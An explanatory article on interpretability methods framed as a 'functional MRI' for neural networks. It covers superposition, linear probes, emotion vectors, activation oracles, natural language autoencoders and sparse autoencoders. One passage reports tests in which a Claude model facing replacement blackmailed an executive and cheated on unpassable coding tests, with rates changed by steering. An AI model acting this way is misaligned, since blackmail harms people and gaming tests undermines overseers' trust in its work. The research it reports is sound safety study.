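# Toward a "functional MRI" for neural networks: what interpretability tools can map and where their findings agree

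## What a functional MRI for a neural network would have to do

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. An automatic training procedure sets these numbers, so the builders of a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can look up every one and still be unable to say why the model produced one sentence and not another. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) lets brain researchers see which regions of a living brain take part in a task. Researchers and journalists have borrowed the name for a tool, so far built only in parts, that would show what a network is doing inside in terms people can understand and check.

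### How a transformer processes text

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) explains that these models first cut text into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces these with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291. An embedding step then replaces each identifier with a vector, a list of numbers (thousands in a large model) that the network learned during training.

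The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, then lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" appears earlier in the passage. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward layer), works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector at each position instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

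The built-in units of the MLP are its neurons, and each one does simple arithmetic. In an example from Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a neuron receives the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the previous layer and multiplies them by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, or about 0.67, which is the neuron's response. A neighbouring neuron with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3.02. Its response is zero, because a function called ReLU replaces any negative sum with zero.

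A neural network's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its internal responses, called activations, change with each input. The weights are roughly the network's anatomy and the activations are its activity, so an instrument modelled on fMRI would mostly measure activations.

### What functional MRI measures

An fMRI scanner tracks blood oxygen rather than recording neurons directly. Active brain tissue uses more oxygen, and the body sends it more fresh blood than it needs. Oxygen-rich blood has different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood, and the scanner detects this difference as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. According to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*, the signal peaks five to six seconds after the activity and changes by only 0.5 to 1.5 percent in most brain areas. *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI*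 calls it a correlate of neural activity and not a measure of it. That correlation can fail. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025) describes "discordant" places in the cortex where the signal and oxygen use moved in opposite directions.

The unit of an fMRI image is the voxel, a small block of tissue a few millimetres across that contains a great many neurons. Researchers can learn little from a single image, because the whole brain is active all the time, so they compare activity during two tasks that ideally differ in one respect. They call such a pair a localizer. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) had 52 volunteers read twelve-word sentences and lists of pronounceable nonsense such as "KNORNEPTS GOWLED TROR". Voxels that respond more to the sentences belong to the language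 network. The team ran six versions of the task, from pressing a button to answering comprehension questions, and each volunteer did several. Within each volunteer, the different versions identified the same voxels, though their exact locations varied from person to person.

However, when the volunteers had a real task to do, a second brain network also became active. This network supports many kinds of demanding tasks, and it responded to both sentences and nonsense. So even a well-established localizer can engage more than the ability it is meant to isolate.

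Researchers compare results across brains using an atlas, which divides the cortex into standard parcels. The commonly used Schaefer atlas has a version with 100 parcels, and another scheme divides the cortex into seven large networks. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses both, along with a set of parcels for language models.

### Where the comparison breaks down

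Some researchers apply fMRI methods directly to language models. *FNF* (2026) treats the signals of a model's neurons as if they were fMRI signals and runs a standard brain-imaging analysis on them. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applies localizers developed for people to language models. The main difference between the two fields is that the data from a language model are far better than a scanner's.

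Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the founders of this line of research, listed the advantages of studying artificial neural networks over brains in a note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A researcher can record every neuron in a network without noise, on as many inputs as she likes, and return to the same neurons later. She also has every connection and its strength. She can silence a neuron, force it to a chosen value or rewrite part of the wiring. Researchers in different laboratories can also study identical copies of a network, which they can't do with a brain.

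Measuring everything in a network is not enough to understand it, as a test on a much simpler machine shows. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used the methods of neuroscience to study a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and early video games, as it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They had the full wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and the state of each one at every moment. When they removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 of the removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and some of the remaining few hundred stopped only one game. By the usual logic of such studies, the chip therefore has a "Donkey Kong transistor".

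In the microprocessor that Jonas and Kording studied, the transistors that only one game needs belong to general parts such as adders, which that game happens to use in a way the others do not. They are not specific to the game. Engineers understand this chip completely, as registers, an arithmetic unit and a cycle of fetching and carrying out instructions, but none of the analyses recovered that account. Jonas and Kording had perfect data and unlimited experiments, but no method for getting from such data to the right description. Interpretability researchers are in much the same position, except that the systems they study are far larger and they have no engineer's account to check their findings against.

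In one respect, the brain may be easier to map than an artificial network. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* that if biological learning acts more locally than the training of artificial networks does, it may produce more modular brains, whose functions are easier to localize. A localizer finds something in any system, so its finding a part doesn't show that the part has only one function.

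### The "MRI for AI"

The comparison reached a wide public in March 2025, when Anthropic presented a method for tracing the steps its model Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to reach an answer. *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025) likened the method to the fMRI scans that show which brain regions matter most in different aspects of cognition. Josh Batson, one of the researchers, told Kahn that in a year or two they would know more about how these models think than about how people do, because they can run any experiment they want on the models. Kahn also reported that Anthropic acknowledged that the method only approximates the model, leaves out how attention shifts, and took an expert several hours to trace a prompt of a few dozen words.

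A month later, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the field's aim as "the analogue of a highly precise and accurate MRI" for the inner workings of a model. Anthropic's own goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet that, on the trend at the time, a sophisticated and reliable "MRI for AI" that worked on very advanced models would arrive within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Judging progress toward the 2027 goal requires audits of real models.

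Kahn had in mind a research instrument that shows which parts are involved in a task, whereas Amodei had in mind a medical one. He wrote of a "brain scan" that would find tendencies to lie or to seek power, used the way a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. Medical use requires more, because a doctor has to know what a healthy scan looks like and how often the machine misses a tumour. A good map of functions might therefore exist for years before anyone could use it for diagnosis.

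### Features, neurons and superposition

A map also needs a basic unit. The neuron is the obvious candidate, but it seemed more promising in early work on image recognition than it later did in language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers could find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between neurons. Amodei gives the example of a car detector, a neuron that combines signals for wheels below with other visual signals. When he and Olah turned to language models at Anthropic, they found a few neurons as clear as that, but most responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon in the brain mixed selectivity.

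Most of the field has therefore moved from neurons to features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, though the term is used loosely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing to any. Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction. The activations at one point in a network form a vector, a list of numbers that gives a position in a space with one dimension per number. The further that position lies along the feature's direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In some older language models, for instance, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" leads roughly to "queen", as one would expect if gender had its own direction.

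Directions explain how a network could hold more features than it has neurons. That it does so is the superposition hypothesis, and a case with three features and two dimensions is small enough to compute by hand. Elhage and his co-authors found that for three equally important and equally rare features the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
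- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose an input contains only A, at full strength. The network stores the vector (1, 0). To compute the amount of each feature, it multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the products. The result is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The two wrong values are interference, which occurs because the directions are not at right angles. Since both are negative, ReLU sets them to zero and the network recovers A exactly.

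If A and B occur together, the stored vector is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and −1 for C. After ReLU, the network has the right two features at half their true strength. If all three occur together, their directions cancel to (0, 0) and the network can't recover any of them. The scheme therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each occurs independently on one input in a hundred, two or more coincide on about three inputs in ten thousand, so the network can store the third feature with few errors. If each occurs independently on half of all inputs, two or more coincide half the time.

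The same numbers illustrate how polysemantic neurons could arise. Suppose the two coordinates are the neurons a researcher can record. The first neuron has a value of 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. It responds to all three features, and even a perfect recording of it cannot distinguish B from C, so the individual neuron is the wrong unit to examine.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that some learned superposition. With five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when all five were common, and represented more as they became rarer. This shows that superposition happens in some networks, but the team called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones, where features differ in importance and often occur together. The evidence for large models is less direct. Much of it comes from sparse autoencoders,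 which are separate models that learn to reconstruct activations from a few active entries in a long list of candidate features.

### Correlation and intervention

Finding a direction that tracks a concept establishes only a correlation, and a localizer can do no more than that. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes a correlation that could have misled a whole field. The activations of language models that have only processed written text predict activity in the auditory cortex of people listening to speech. Word length alone would be enough to produce this result, because long written words tend to be long when spoken, so the models need not have learned anything about sound. When Toneva's group located the information about word length inside a model and disrupted it, the model's activations no longer predicted activity in the auditory cortex.

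An intervention deliberately changes a network's activations to see the effect on its output, or on a prediction made from those activations. He and colleagues list the common forms, which set an activation to zero, to its average, to a noisy version of itself, or to the value it had on another input. Researchers can also amplify a feature. Anthropic did this with the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

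These experiments test different things. If the model fails at a task without a part, that part was necessary for the task, at least on the inputs tested. If replacing the part's activation with its activation from another input changes the answer to match that input, the part is sufficient to alter the behaviour, though the same behaviour might also arise in other ways. The most informative result is a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only one ability and removing another harms only a different one. If removing a part has no effect, the result is hard to interpret, because other components sometimes take over. Even when removal does have an effect, it may not reveal what the part does. An intervention showed that the Donkey Kong transistor was necessary for the game, but the obvious account of what the transistor did was wrong.

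### Five requirements

Neuroscientists disagree about what it means to understand a brain, but He and colleagues find that prediction, control and simplicity recur in the debate. All three also apply to neural networks. A functional MRI for a neural network would have to meet five requirements: these three, plus a map that covers most of the network and that other researchers can reproduce.

- Coverage is the share of the model's computation that the map accounts for. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and guessed that even a small model may hold a billion or more. On that guess the map showed about three percent of the features, and a fault could sit anywhere in the rest.
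- Readability means that a person can understand an entry on the map, in a reasonable time, and that other people would understand the same thing by it.
- Causal support means that changing the part the map points to changes the model's behaviour in the way the label implies. The chip shows that some change in behaviour is too low a bar.
- Repeatability means that the same finding comes back when another team repeats the work, or when the same team runs its method again from a different random start. fMRI earned its standing partly through localizers that meet this test, and lost some of it through statistical errors.
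- Prediction on new inputs means that the map says in advance what the model will do in cases that played no part in drawing it. An explanation that fits only the examples behind it may be a story about those examples.

A method can do well on one of these requirements and badly on another. Recording every activation gives complete coverage, but the result is unreadable. An expert could read one of the step-by-step traces of 2025 in several hours, but each trace covered only one short prompt.

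Findings can agree across methods or across models, and the two kinds of agreement mean different things. If two methods give the same answer about one model, the answer is less likely to be an artifact of either method, unless both rely on the same assumption, such as that features are directions. If one method gives the same answer about many models, the finding may be a general fact about how networks learn, as the early circuits researchers expected of features. Alternatively, the method might give that answer for any network, which testing it on an untrained one would reveal. Agreement between models also may not extend to location. Everyone in the study by Gao and colleagues had a language network, but the exact voxels differed from person to person. Similarly, two copies of a network trained from different random starts could use different neurons for the same function, and a map that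 listed only neurons would miss the shared function.

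## Reading activations with probes and with models that describe them in words

If a network represents a concept as a direction, a researcher can look for that direction instead of a neuron. The easiest way to do this is with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. More recently, researchers have trained language models to take another model's activations as input and describe them in English. A probe is easy to understand but detects only one concept. A model that describes activations can report on almost anything, but nobody knows how it produces its descriptions, and many of the details are false.

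### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, a researcher collects texts that contain a concept and texts that don't. She runs the model on all of them and records the activations at one layer and one token position. She uses part of this data to fit a direction that separates the two groups, and the rest to test how often that direction classifies a text correctly.

The simplest fit is a difference of means. If m₁ is the average activation for texts with the concept and m₀ the average for texts without it, the direction is

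w = m₁ − m₀

The score of a new activation h is w·h, the sum of the products of the matching numbers in w and h. The probe classifies the concept as present if the score exceeds a threshold. A natural threshold is the score of the midpoint between the two averages.

The blog Astral Codex Ten explains probes with an imaginary network of three neurons, whose average activation for thoughts of cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35). If the average for other subjects is (0.1, 0.2, 0.25), then w, the difference between the two averages, is (0.7, −0.2, 0.1). The halfway point is (0.45, 0.1, 0.3), so the threshold is 0.315 − 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.325. A new text with the activation (0.6, 0.2, 0.5) scores 0.42 − 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.43, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies it as a text about cats.

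Logistic regression is the other common fit. It turns the score into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and adjusts w and the constant b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. This often separates the examples better than a difference of means does, because the fit can exploit any number that helps, including numbers that help only by accident.

Brain researchers apply the same procedure to fMRI and call it multi-voxel pattern analysis. They treat each image as a list of voxel values, train a classifier on some of the images to tell, say, whether a volunteer was looking at faces or houses, and test it on the rest. Unlike a localizer, which compares the two conditions one voxel at a time, a classifier can succeed even if no single voxel differs clearly between them. The method is mathematically the same as probing a network, with voxels in place of neurons,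 and has the same weaknesses.

### Why an accurate probe can mislead

Like a localizer, a probe shows only a correlation, so it can detect a concept perfectly even if the model never uses it. Suppose the later layers of the three-neuron network receive only a weighted sum of its activations, with weights (0.2, 0.7, 0). Adding the cat direction to an activation raises the probe's score by 0.54 but changes what the later layers receive by 0.14 − 0.14 + 0 = 0, so the output stays the same.

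A probe also reflects any peculiarities of its training examples. If all the cat texts were about pets and all the others were about tax law, the direction might separate pets from everything else, and the probe would then classify a text about a dog as one about cats. The usual test on held-out texts would not reveal the problem, because those texts have the same peculiarity.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, ran into a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted a probe for what a character feels, even when the character hides the feeling or talks about something else, so they fitted a logistic regression to several kinds of such dialogues. On held-out dialogues, it picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with 6.7 percent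 for guessing. But when they ran the probe over a large collection of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little discernible emotional content. They suspected that the probe had learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

Probes can fail when the model changes, as well as when the data does. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted probes to small models and then kept training the models. Within 1,500 further steps, the probes were close to chance. The information was still there, since a simple map from the new activations to the old ones, fitted without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. Anyone who uses probes to monitor a model during training therefore has to recalibrate them. The problem is worse if developers penalise the model for activations along a probe's direction. As Astral Codex Ten points out, training can then move the concept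 to a direction the probe doesn't cover.

### Emotion vectors

The same study by Sofroniew and colleagues contains a more successful case. For each of 171 emotions, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all stories for the emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. Finally, they removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion. The resulting emotion vector can be used as a probe by measuring how far an activation lies along it.

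The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user writes that he feels great and has just taken some Tylenol, and asks for more. When the team raised the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, although the user expressed no fear.

It is harder to show that a vector tracks the model's own state and not an emotion it has recognised in the text. The team compared readings at the end of the user's message with readings at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. When a sensible reply would have a different emotional tone from the message, the two sets of readings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). The readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with those over the reply, while the readings from the user's message correlated with them at 0.59. So by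 the colon, the vectors mostly reflect the upcoming reply.

Sofroniew and colleagues found two sets of emotion vectors, nearly at right angles to each other. One set represents the emotion of whoever is speaking, and the other represents the other party's emotion. Both sets work the same way whether the speaker is the user or the assistant, and they also appear in dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2". These results support a narrower claim than Astral Codex Ten's suggestion that models seem to have different vectors for their own emotions and for other people's. The team found no vector that stays active to represent the assistant's mood throughout a conversation, and it stresses that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

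Steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it runs, provides stronger evidence. The team first had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and used its choices to compute a chess-style rating for each activity. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings, and adding that vector raised ratings by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's activity and the ratings predicted well how steering with that vector would change the ratings (r = 0.85).

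Steering also changed behaviour that matters for safety. In one test scenario the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a twentieth of the typical activation's length raised the rate to 72 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time with the vector strongly subtracted and about 70 percent of the time with it strongly added. In one of these steered runs, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text.

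The labels are still a rough guide, because a vector can clearly affect behaviour even when a researcher may not be able to predict the direction from its name. Adding the "happy" vector reduced blackmail, and so did adding the "sad" one. A moderate dose of "angry" increased it, but at a high dose the model exposed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to blackmail with.

### Models that answer questions about activations

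An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and puts their content into words. One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle starts as a copy of the target model. The researcher gives it a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether a text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

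h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector, so the formula scales v to the length of h before adding it.

The team trained its oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the target model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to produce up to 20 tokens of the text before or after the recorded activations. Any text can supply examples of this kind, because the text itself is the answer. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, took ten hours on one high-end processor.

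The tests were much harder than the training. In one test, the target models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, it identified hidden instructions 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent. None of the training activations came from a model with a secret, so the oracle had learned something more general than its training tasks.

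A good score may still be weak evidence about the target's internals. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that methods can perform well on a common test without any access to the target's internals, and finds that descriptions often reflect the verbalizer's world knowledge more than the target's knowledge. A related problem is text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and uses it to give an answer that any reader of the text could give.

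In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to make text inversion less useful. They split the reasoning a model writes before answering into two parts, then asked oracles about the second part using activations from the first. A language model chose questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first part alone. Together with changes such as reading five layers instead of one, this raised the chance-adjusted score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435. The answers became less vague, but the oracles still made things up frequently. Oracles trained on narrow tasks consistently failed to beat a simple linear probe.

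### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles can only learn from questions whose answers someone already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a short English text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Both begin as copies of the target model, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer under study. Training makes the average squared distance between the two activations as small as possible:

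L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. If the activation h is (0.6, 0.8) and its reconstruction ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the squared distance between them is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.4, the fraction explained is 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

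Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the team first trained both parts on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 read the text and wrote these summaries to describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at that point. After this stage, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance. Reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, raised that to 60 to 80 percent.

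The loss does not require the text to be true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. In a familiar philosophical example, "the man drinking a martini" can pick out the right guest at a party even if his glass contains water.

The loss can also fail to reward a true description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) shows this for activations of length 1, for which the smallest achievable error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation could be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), all equally likely. A description that rules out the last two is informative, but the average of the remaining two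 is (0, 0), so the smallest error is still 2, the same as with no description. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up using the description. The description then helps by excluding candidates that the noisy copy alone would not rule out.

Lek and colleagues tested whether the descriptions contain useful information, using four NLAs that Anthropic had released for openly available models. A second language model, given only the description, answered questions about features of the original text, such as its topic and grammar, with 79 to 86 percent accuracy. It picked the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found similar figures for Claude models. For Opus 4.6, though, reinforcement learning raised the classification score only from 83 to 86 percent,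 so most of it came from the summaries.

### Catching invented descriptions

The most direct check compares a description with the text that produced the activation. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, one text gives the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description contains the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Across the four released NLAs, the text contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 percent of the descriptions' assertions.

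That figure may overstate the share of assertions that are false about the activation, because a correct report of something the model represents but the text doesn't mention would also count as unsupported. Many false details are also close to the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an NLA might name the wrong book about Korean history when the text was about Korean history. They also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. More training alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, though Flow-NLA slowed the increase.

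An easy way to check a claim without the source text is to see whether it recurs. In the Anthropic experiments, claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Bauer and colleagues similarly asked oracles each question ten times. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 47 percent of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of the ten attempts agreed, 94 percent were right, but this meant discarding four fifths of the items.

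One can also change a claim in the description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Dingeto did this with 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA and found that the reconstruction depended on only about 2 percent of them. The true share is probably higher, because the test often misses claims that matter. The reconstruction stayed accurate when he paraphrased the description but became much worse when he masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the gist. Probes recovered specific facts from the same activations much less accurately than the gist, so the verbalizer probably added many details that were never in the activations.

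In artificial settings where he knew the true content of every activation, Dingeto also found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, false wording that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording but still relied on the true claims, so swapping one in exposes the codes. Large NLAs seem unlikely to develop such codes, because when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the NLAs' descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French, the reconstructions barely got worse.

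### Scoring both against the five requirements

A probe covers little by design, because it reads one concept that somebody chose in advance. Verbalizers are more useful when nobody knows what to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one such case, NLA descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect, and then find, training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Probably nobody would have built a probe for that beforehand. But verbalizers take far more computation. A probe needs one multiplication per number in the activation, while an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token becomes impractical for transcripts of more than about ten thousand tokens.

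The verbalizer's output is in English, but that doesn't make it easier to interpret than a probe's, because the writing gets worse during training and may contradict itself. A probe outputs a number with a label, and a reader can inspect the examples used to define that label.

Both can have causal support, but it has to come from a separate test. For emotion vectors, it came from steering. For NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of Opus 4.6 composing a rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and adjusting related words. They then steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions, and it ended the couplet with the new rhyme about half the time. A better reconstruction score can't replace such a test, since *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that reconstructing activations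 better did not necessarily mean reconstructing behaviour better.

A clear strength of difference-of-means probes is that the same examples always give the same direction, because the method has no random start. Different examples can also give fairly similar results. For instance, emotion vectors from stories and from dialogues gave similar readings on the same texts. With verbalizers, the choice of starting summaries matters. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that asked Claude to fill the summaries with a love of Carthage, to see whether the verbalizer would repeat it. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which different starts gave similar reconstruction scores but explanations that differed in plausibility.

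Verbalizers transfer to slightly altered models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused NLAs on lightly retrained versions of four models, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested unchanged verbalizers on models trained to conceal a secret word, and the verbalizers named the word at 14 to 27 percent of token positions.

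Verbalizers have done worst at predicting behaviour on new inputs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising behaviours from ordinary use and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. It did no better with an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the edited concept and the behaviour, but the NLA's descriptions included a causal link between them for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour. The experiment did not include linear probes.

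A probe is the better choice today for a fixed question with good labelled examples. Astral Codex Ten calls probes a workhorse of the field, and Dingeto recommends them as a check on verbalizers. When he trained a small model to keep chosen facts readable, a probe could reliably tell true descriptions of those facts from false ones, but the facts must be chosen in advance. Bauer and colleagues consider oracles useful for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, and especially for computation that never appears in the model's written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs in audits to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means. They advise reading the descriptions for recurring themes and treating any single factual claim with suspicion.

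## The units of a map: learned features or the network's own neurons

A map of a whole model needs a standard list of parts that can be active or inactive, like the voxels in an fMRI image. Probes and verbalizers do not provide one. Since 2023, most researchers have taken that list from sparse autoencoders because they considered a network's own neurons too polysemantic to use. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire who had helped spread that view, argued that it was a mistake. Several groups have since tested parts of his argument.

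### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the recorded activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of numbers f, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the activation, x̂. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to compare language models, gives the two steps as

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

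x̂ = f W_dec + b_dec

Each row of the matrix W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the rows together form the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its corresponding number in f, plus the constant b_dec.

In the standard design, training adjusts both parts to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The sum of the amounts is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight, λ, and the dictionary's size, m. Since the superposition hypothesis implies more features than neurons, m is usually many times the number of values in x. Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a rule known as TopK, in which the encoder keeps the k largest amounts and sets the others to zero.

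In the earlier example, three features are stored in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose an SAE has found these directions, A, B and C, and uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, with no constants. For the activation (1, 0), the encoder returns f = (1, 0, 0), by the same arithmetic as before. The decoder multiplies A by 1 and returns (1, 0), so the error is zero and the penalty is λ. The SAE lists three features even though the network has two neurons, and nobody had to name the features beforehand.

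Two variants have a similar design. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so the transcoder's features stand in for the MLP's computation. A crosscoder uses one dictionary to reconstruct the activations of several layers, or of several models, at once.

### How features and neurons get their labels

An SAE's dictionary is a list of numbered directions without names. To label an entry, a program runs the model on a large collection of text, gathers the passages on which the entry is most active and asks a language model what they have in common. A second language model, given only the label, then predicts which other passages activate the entry, and the label's score is the accuracy of those predictions. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) traces the approach to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2023 proposed labelling every neuron in GPT-2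 XL, an older language model. Researchers now label SAE features in a similar way.

The labels vary in quality. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored the labels of two SAEs with about 32,000 features each. They tested each label on 100 passages that activated its feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give about 0.5. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62.

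Even an accurate label describes only the texts that activate a part, which may give little information about the part's effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron adds the word "John" both in answers about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in answers about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The automated description of the texts that activate this neuron does not mention John.

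### What the features leave out

An SAE's reconstruction is never perfect, and the missing part affects the model's performance. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. They explained at least 65 percent of the variance, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token, according to the company's report in its online research journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The same year, OpenAI researchers found that replacing GPT-4's activations at one point with an SAE's reconstructions reduced its performance to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

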